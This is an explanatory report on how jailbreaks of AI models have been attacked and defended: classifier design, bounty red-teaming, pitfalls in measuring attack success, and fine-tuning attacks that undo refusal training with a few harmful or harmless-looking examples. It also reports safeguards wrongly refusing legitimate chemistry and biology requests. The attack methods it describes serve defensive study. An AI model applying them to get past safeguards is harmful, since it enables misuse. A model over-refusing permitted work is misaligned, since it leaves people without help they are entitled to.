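# How fine-tuning, images, audio, tools and agents reopened attacks on AI safeguards

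## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the ways a model can be reached

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train these models on enormous collections of writing, a stage known as pretraining. They then train them further to be useful and to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a poison or breaking into a computer. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after its release in late 2022, and developers have been patching them since, mostly with typed conversation in mind. The same models can now also process pictures and speech, be trained further on customers' data, operate software, and read web pages and email on a user's behalf. Each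 of these additions gives attackers another way to attempt a jailbreak.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a narrower definition. The attacker starts with a forbidden request P, submits an altered version P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can only type into a chat window, and has no access to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses), the earlier conversation, or the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. This definition suited chatbots in 2023, but it leaves out someone who retrains the model and then makes the request in plain words. The broader definition needs the word "procedure" to cover that case.

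Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about its model Claude Fable 5, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Minor jailbreaks unlock only behaviour that the company blocks as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

### The layers of defence

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Developers add adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to refuse those too. They need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, developers keep patching while attackers keep looking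 for unpatched weaknesses.

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or training data and blocks what it scores as harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers from written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals (a Chemical Weapons Convention list that includes nerve agents). In the company's own tests, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Most classifiers read text, but a simple kind called an activation probe reads the model's internal state. Both kinds miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, and developers can choose which mistake they would rather make. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that it would miss fewer attacks, accepting that this would frustrate programmers.

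Pointwise detection, in which a classifier checks each message or training example by itself, misses harm that shows only in the aggregate. Account monitoring is meant to catch that harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises single interactions and then analyses the summaries together, to reveal a large influence operation even when each of its messages looks unremarkable. Anthropic can then warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a further step, in which the model itself refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

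Developers stack these layers because each one has holes. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand would pass all three. Assuming independence is generous, though, because a request in a form that confuses the model's refusal training may well confuse the classifier too.

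### Five deployment surfaces

A deployment surface is a channel through which people or outside content can influence a deployed model. Five matter here.

| Surface | Who controls the input | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | The user | The words |
| Image and audio inputs | The user, or whoever made the file | The medium that carries the request |
| Fine-tuning API | The paying customer | The model's weights, by way of training data |
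| Tools | The application's builder and its user | The actions available to the model |
| Outside content | Anyone who can write a page, email or file that an agent will open | The content the agent reads |

A text attack can target more than the message a user types. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) treat the system prompt, the message history, the user's message, the tool definitions and results, and any follow-up as separate regions that an attack can manipulate. For instance, an attacker who reaches the model through a programming interface can invent earlier turns in which the model appears to have complied. Wei and colleagues (2023) excluded such manipulation, so their text results and FAR.AI's assume attackers with different powers.

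A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, and other models accept speech. A user can make the same request through an image or speech instead of typing it, and a filter that checks only typed text does not catch it.

A fine-tuning API is a paid service that lets customers train a developer's model further on their own data without receiving the weights. Businesses use such services to teach a model their house style or product catalogue. The customer's data changes the same weights that hold the model's refusal training, so an attacker can alter that layer of defence directly instead of trying to get past it. Covert malicious fine-tuning uses such a service to train a model to misbehave on disguised requests, while the training data and the model's ordinary behaviour look harmless.

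Tools change a model's output as well as its input. A tool call is a structured output that makes software do something, such as send an email or run code. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A harmful tool call takes effect without a person having to act on it, unlike a harmful answer in chat. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets its Claude models operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods and made it possible to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

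Agents that read outside content can be attacked by someone other than their user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. Account monitoring is much less effective against this attack because the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one.

### Mismatched generalisation

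Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a typed request might answer the same request in another form. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that these goals conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, applies more directly to new ways of reaching a model. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can process a request in a form that its safety training did not cover, and it answers instead of refusing.

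Suppose a publisher trains a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels, using thousands of English questions, each paired with a polite refusal. The model also learned Portuguese in pretraining. A reader who asks in Portuguese who the murderer is may get the name, because refusals learned in English may not carry over to other languages. Quite often they do, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

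Wei and colleagues found evidence that greater ability can create this kind of gap. They put 32 harmful requests into the same disguised form and sent them to two OpenAI models. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor on-topic answers. GPT-4 could read the disguise and gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests. Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models and more data would not close the gap without broader safety training. They also argued that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a filter will miss a harmful request if it cannot read the disguise.

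The explanation has limits, which its authors acknowledged. The companies do not publish their safety-training data, so outsiders can confirm the hypothesis only indirectly. The hypothesis can also become too easy to apply, since any successful attack on an unusual input can be called a mismatch after the fact. A more precise version names in advance the inputs that safety training left out and predicts that safeguards will fail on them. Researchers still use the idea, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it in nearly the original terms.

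### Measuring attacks

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the attacked model complies, as scored by a stated judge. If a tester tries each of ten harmful requests five times, and the judge marks six of the fifty answers as harmful, those six might belong to four different requests. The attack then worked 12% of the time counted by answer, but 40% counted by request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that, despite the name, published rates count the attacker's goals and not the individual attacks, so a reader would see 40%.

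Counted this way, the success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which samples many answers under varied settings, beat an established attack by 89% to 31% on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the set-up and found that the sampling method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the established attack had only one. They then sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model fifty times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another group's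 comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a similar but not identical judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking by changing how many attempts each attack got and how it arranged them. An attack that rephrases requests went from leading one that wraps them in fiction by 32 percentage points to trailing it by 50.

What the attacker knows also matters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of old prompts may mean only that the developer has seen the list. Timm and colleagues adapted published methods for this reason, but they left out attacks that search step by step against a live model. They state that passing their tests does not guarantee security.

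An attack's measured success also depends on the judge. Gao (2026) observes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper leaves the scoring to software. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that uses rarely spoken languages on 150 pairs of request and model. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted four (2.7%). When they read the final answers from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 were the request translated back into English. The attack ranked first of eight under two judges and last under the third.

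Judges can also undercount jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), eight automated graders gave rates from 1.0% to 24.8% on the same set of responses, partly because several small models labelled compliant answers as evasive. Such errors could make a defence look better than it is. One remedy is to use a panel of judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if four of five judges, from five different companies, agree that the answer is harmful.

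Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors may differ from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail on 50% of requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Suppose that on one system the judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the safe answers. The reported failure rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. If on the other system it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, the reported rate is 46%, a 14-point gap between equally safe systems. Comparisons between surfaces can go wrong in the same way, since a judge built for chat answers may do worse on speech transcripts or logs of tool calls.

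The choice of test requests can also distort how effective an attack appears. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models complied with 31% to 52% of that set without any attack. An attack tested on such requests therefore starts from a much higher compliance rate than one tested on requests that models nearly always refuse.

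Even a sound jailbreak success rate measures only how often a model complies, not the consequences. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks starts with what the attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been graded severe. The same output today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

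### Two meanings of "reopened"

An old attack may work again through a new channel, with the model answering a request that it refuses as typed text. Mismatched generalisation predicts such failures. A fair test sends the same requests as text and through the new channel, with the same judge and number of tries, and compares the success rates. A high success rate on the new channel alone is weak evidence that the channel made the difference, because the model might have answered the typed requests too.

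A new channel may also permit attacks that were impossible in text chat. A user cannot change a model's weights by typing into a chat window, and a stranger cannot plant instructions in a conversation with a chatbot that reads nothing from outside. Text chat therefore offers no baseline for these attacks, so researchers compare the model before and after fine-tuning, or the agent with and without the planted text.

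Image inputs allow both old attacks in a new form, such as a photograph of a written request, and attacks that depend on the channel itself, such as an image whose pixels a program has tuned to sway the model. Nobody could type the signal that such a tuned image carries. A developer can try to extend refusal training and classifiers to cover the new form of an old attack. For attacks that depend on the channel, the developer may have to limit who can train the model, which actions it can take, or how much weight it gives to what it reads.

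## How far attacks were contained in text chat

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand and shared the ones that worked. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used a program to search for strings of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The program needed a model's weights, so they ran it on openly published models, but some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. The program could generate new strings if a developer filtered out the old ones.

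Refusal training was the main defence at the time, and on its own it did little against determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested several versions of an Anthropic model on a sample of prompts written by paid attackers. A version with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. That figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that the model's answers were often harmless even when it didn't refuse. Refusal training reduced it only to about 14%. A safety classifier on the input cut it to 2%, and adding a second one on the output cut it to 0.5%. Much of the progress in text chat since 2023 has come from classifiers like these.

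### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic uses a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, to generate training data for its "constitutional" classifiers. A language model without refusal training writes questions that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases this material and rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. The training data also includes harmless questions from contractors as examples of ordinary use. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for examples from real attackers.

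The input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks harmful requests. It also blocks attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the question.

After each token (a word or fragment of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. The training data has labels only for whole answers, as harmful or harmless, so training compares the estimate after every token with the whole answer's label and adds up the errors. Because a decision to stop can't be reversed, training gradually replaces each estimate in this calculation with the highest one so far. This teaches the classifier to raise its estimate only when it is confident that the answer will be harmful.

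### Attacks for a bounty

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the system to answer all of a set of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants knew how the system was built, so these were adaptive attacks. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "more than 3,000".

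None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five in full detail.

Sharma and colleagues required all ten answers because a person without expertise would need reliable help at many steps of making a weapon. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each step, about the rate the best participant managed across all reports. The chance of getting good answers for all steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker cannot fill the gaps from a textbook.

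The grades could overstate or understate what attackers could achieve. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automated judge, for instance by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. But participants were paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifier, although a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

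A bigger limitation is that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks for that reason alone, and would be too restrictive to sell.

The often-quoted fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4% comes from a later, more practical version, which Sharma and colleagues tested only with machine-generated attacks. They had first removed any attack that failed on a model without refusal training, which helps explain why the starting figure was so high. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounted to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to be statistically significant. However, this version's rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the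 same method to the broader rules from the bounty programme, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The successful attackers disguised text, used role-play and replaced dangerous words with harmless ones.

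Anthropic argued that breaking the safeguards was easier in the contest than it would be in real life. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in normal service. Both points are fair, but people planning serious harm may be willing to spend longer than a week.

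### Reading the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or they could get the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Both attacks worked because separate classifiers checked the input and the output, and neither assessed the two together.

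Such tricks can make a model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore receive worse advice. But the gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggested that someone could find a third that reduced accuracy less.

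Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the question. It worked better but took 50% more computation, so they put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. This first classifier can flag conversations on weak evidence, because it passes them to the exchange classifier instead of refusing them.

In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe. While the model writes, the probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal state by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Training averages these scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not stop a harmless answer. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers it uses. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared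 with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

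| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The later design clearly costs less, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker because it rests on so few serious jailbreaks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four, and a drop from four to one could be chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty between rounds.

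Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third relative to the first design as rebuilt for this comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

Nobody in the final round, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. The two-stage version held up less well. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation had also given attackers an advantage in 2023, when defences were much weaker.

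### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's measurements are useful because developers' own tests are hard to compare with one another. Its staff act as attackers and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break with a jailbreak that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but the two systems were chosen from a wider set in which progress was uneven. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

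The subject of the request matters about as much as the model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers concentrate their extra classifiers on a few subjects, some of which are also easier to block because they have fewer harmless uses. On other subjects, the institute found that models sometimes answered harmful requests without a jailbreak.

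The institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. It also warns, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023, that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its classifier does not improve too.

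The time experts need to find a jailbreak is an imperfect measure of danger, because it does not measure whether the model's answers were accurate or whether a beginner could use them. The institute expects that a beginner would need far longer to devise such an attack, but one who finds a working jailbreak online can use it until the developer blocks it.

### Jailbreaks reported in 2026

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested these defences on a model with strong hacking skills. Its system card, a safety document, called breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to SC Media, the UK institute took a few hours to jailbreak the launch version for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two days had extended the method to multi-step attacks.

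Soon after the launch, someone outside the company also claimed a jailbreak, but Anthropic denied it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Another jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the model would resist new ones.

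Differences between companies remained large. Later that month, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

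Two days earlier, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) had reported a bleaker result. Researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. No model resisted completely, even on the subject that developers guard most heavily. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because 88% is the highest rate that Cisco reported, and getting some information out of a chatbot may be much easier than getting reliable help with a whole class of attacks.

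More recent releases have improved in some areas and got worse in others. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers that may catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse.

The same month, the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable. However, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour on Claude.ai. Refusal training evidently does not improve with every release, and developers rely on other safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as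 the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### What "contained" can mean

Attacks in text chat were contained if that means a jailbreak now takes more effort and gets less useful help from the model. On the best-defended systems, the time an expert needed to get general help with biological weapons rose from minutes to hours, and some of the tricks that still work make the model's answers worse. The UK institute argues that such delays are valuable, though temporary, because they give governments and companies time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available elsewhere.

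Attacks in text chat were contained only on a few subjects and on some companies' models, and attackers still found ways through in 2026. The safeguards also refuse some legitimate requests, a problem that average refusal rates can hide. A rate of 0.05% across all traffic is negligible to most people, but the mistakes fall mainly on those who work near the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues had already seen more wrongful refusals on chemistry questions in 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

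Even this partial success may not carry over to other ways of deploying a model. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers in a chatbot with preset questions and left open how well they would work elsewhere. The UK institute warns that a fine-tuning API may add weaknesses that are hard to fix.

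## Fine-tuning services: a few examples undo refusal training

On 22 August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). In OpenAI's example, three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, cost $2.40. To preserve the model's safety features, the company screened training data with its moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4.

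The first public attack came in October. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied, for less than $0.20. They then sent the model 330 different harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated most harmful rose from 1.8% before the training to 88.8% after it. Training on a hundred examples instead of ten raised the share to 91.8%.

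The test requests did not overlap with the training data, so the model had largely stopped refusing rather than just memorised ten bad answers. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by the same researchers, suggests that the training only removed restraints on bad behaviour the model was already capable of.

None of this triggered OpenAI's screening. Qi and colleagues expected that stricter screening would eventually catch openly harmful data, so they also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged unconditional obedience. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Fine-tuning on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Putting the same appeal to obedience in the prompt, without training, had no effect.

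### Damage without an attacker

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to 31.8% with one and 23.9% with the other. The rate for Llama 2 7B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%.

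Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakened refusals. A network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training a model only to be helpful may also upset the balance between helping and refusing. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suspect the original safety training covered these subjects less well, but they could not check.

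A customer may remove a model's safeguards through fine-tuning without noticing. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and tests only whether it teaches well may deploy a tutor that answers questions the original model would have refused. It is also unclear who would be liable, since one company built the safeguards and another removed them.

### The same attacks on GPT-4

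In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, which was more capable and refused more reliably, was also harder to retrain. They worked with OpenAI before the company offered GPT-4 fine-tuning widely. They trained the model on 340 harmful examples whose answers came from a weaker open model. On 59 test requests, the share of harmful answers, as judged by a person, rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The 6.8% overstates how often the original model gave harmful answers, because it consists of four mild requests, such as one for tax advice. Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245.

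The retrained GPT-4 also stayed about as capable as before, scoring 81.3% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 82.0% for the original. This is an advantage over jailbreaks in text chat, many of which make the model's answers worse. By training GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers, the attacker had gained access to GPT-4's own knowledge.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 rejected openly harmful datasets. It also rejected the data used by Zhan and colleagues, which had passed when they wrote their paper. But harmless data got through, and some of it greatly weakened the model's refusals. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that each model answered before and after training.

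| Study | Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless examples | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,000 other harmless examples | 0.8% | 1.3% |

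Rates from different studies are not comparable. Pelrine and colleagues made compliance easier by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer with each request. GPT-4 still refused before fine-tuning, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 63.7% of requests even without fine-tuning. Their most harmful fine-tuned version of GPT-4 complied with 80.8% of requests when given the opening and 3.5% when not. Fine-tuning on harmless data had therefore left most of GPT-4's refusals in place for users who didn't supply an opening, but had made them very easy to get around.

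The last two rows show how hard it would be to screen fine-tuning data for this risk. Both datasets looked harmless, but the one with a tenth as many examples caused nearly all the damage to refusal training.

Pelrine and colleagues also trained GPT-4 to disparage a politician by mixing a small number of hostile examples into a large ordinary dataset. The share of its answers about her that were negative rose from 5% to nearly all. A company that trains a model on its users' conversations could introduce such a bias by accident. The researchers concluded that developers have to test each new way of using a model, even if the model has not changed.

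### Why so few examples are enough

Fine-tuning on only ten examples can undo refusal training that may have used many thousands. It changes the weights that hold the refusal training, but that does not explain why so few examples are enough. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

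Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of continuing in the same way. Suppose refusal training cuts the probability of a compliant opening to one in a thousand but leaves the probability of continuing at 90%. The model then gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries and looks safe in testing. But if someone gets it to start with a compliant opening, it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time.

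Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues took the version of this model without refusal training and forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model trained on a lot of ordinary writing will usually continue a refusal once it has started one, so safety training can produce refusals by teaching only the opening words.

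Qi and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without refusal training at each position in a harmful answer. They measured the KL divergence, Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)], where p(w) is the probability that the trained version gives to the next token w, and q(w) is the untrained version's. The divergence is zero where the two agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the two versions continued it similarly. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

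Ordinary training methods make this shortcut likely. Example answers written by people do not begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces harmful openings, so it has few chances to learn to recover from them.

The same theory explains the speed of fine-tuning attacks. The training penalty for each token in the example answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 6.9 at a probability of 0.1% and 0.1 at 90%. A model that refuses gives a compliant opening a low probability, so the opening produces the largest penalties and the largest changes to the weights. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates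 to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers changed the training method so that it strongly resisted shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly resisted later shifts. After full training on harmful examples, this change reduced the rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma, a small open model from Google. It also prevented most of the accidental damage from harmless data and kept most of the benefits customers want from fine-tuning, although Llama's score on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

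This is good evidence that the opening of a response matters a lot in small open models. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on GPT-4 without its weights. Shallowness is also not the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues trained another version of Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, which cut the success of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke this version, though less thoroughly in several cases. Deeper refusals give an attacker more to undo, but they don't prevent the attacker from changing the weights.

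Later work qualifies the idea that safety training is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless replies more clearly as a reply goes on, and most clearly when researchers insert the markers that normally open a reply. The signal is therefore present deep into the answer, even when the model does not act on it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged form of safety training that suppressed harmful tokens over the whole answer about three times as strongly as a standard method did. Developers can evidently make refusals deeper by changing how they train.

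### The providers' first checks

Screening the training data was the first defence, and in 2023 it was lax. Qi and colleagues tested three widely used moderation tools on 100 openly harmful answers. OpenAI's public tool flagged 21, and the other two flagged 17 and 27. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, flagged all 100, so a much stricter screen was already possible. But using it would mean reading customers' private data, and rejecting harmless datasets would make the service useless.

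The provider can also mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into every customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. With one of the harmless datasets, safety examples reduced harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, and doubling their number after that did not help.

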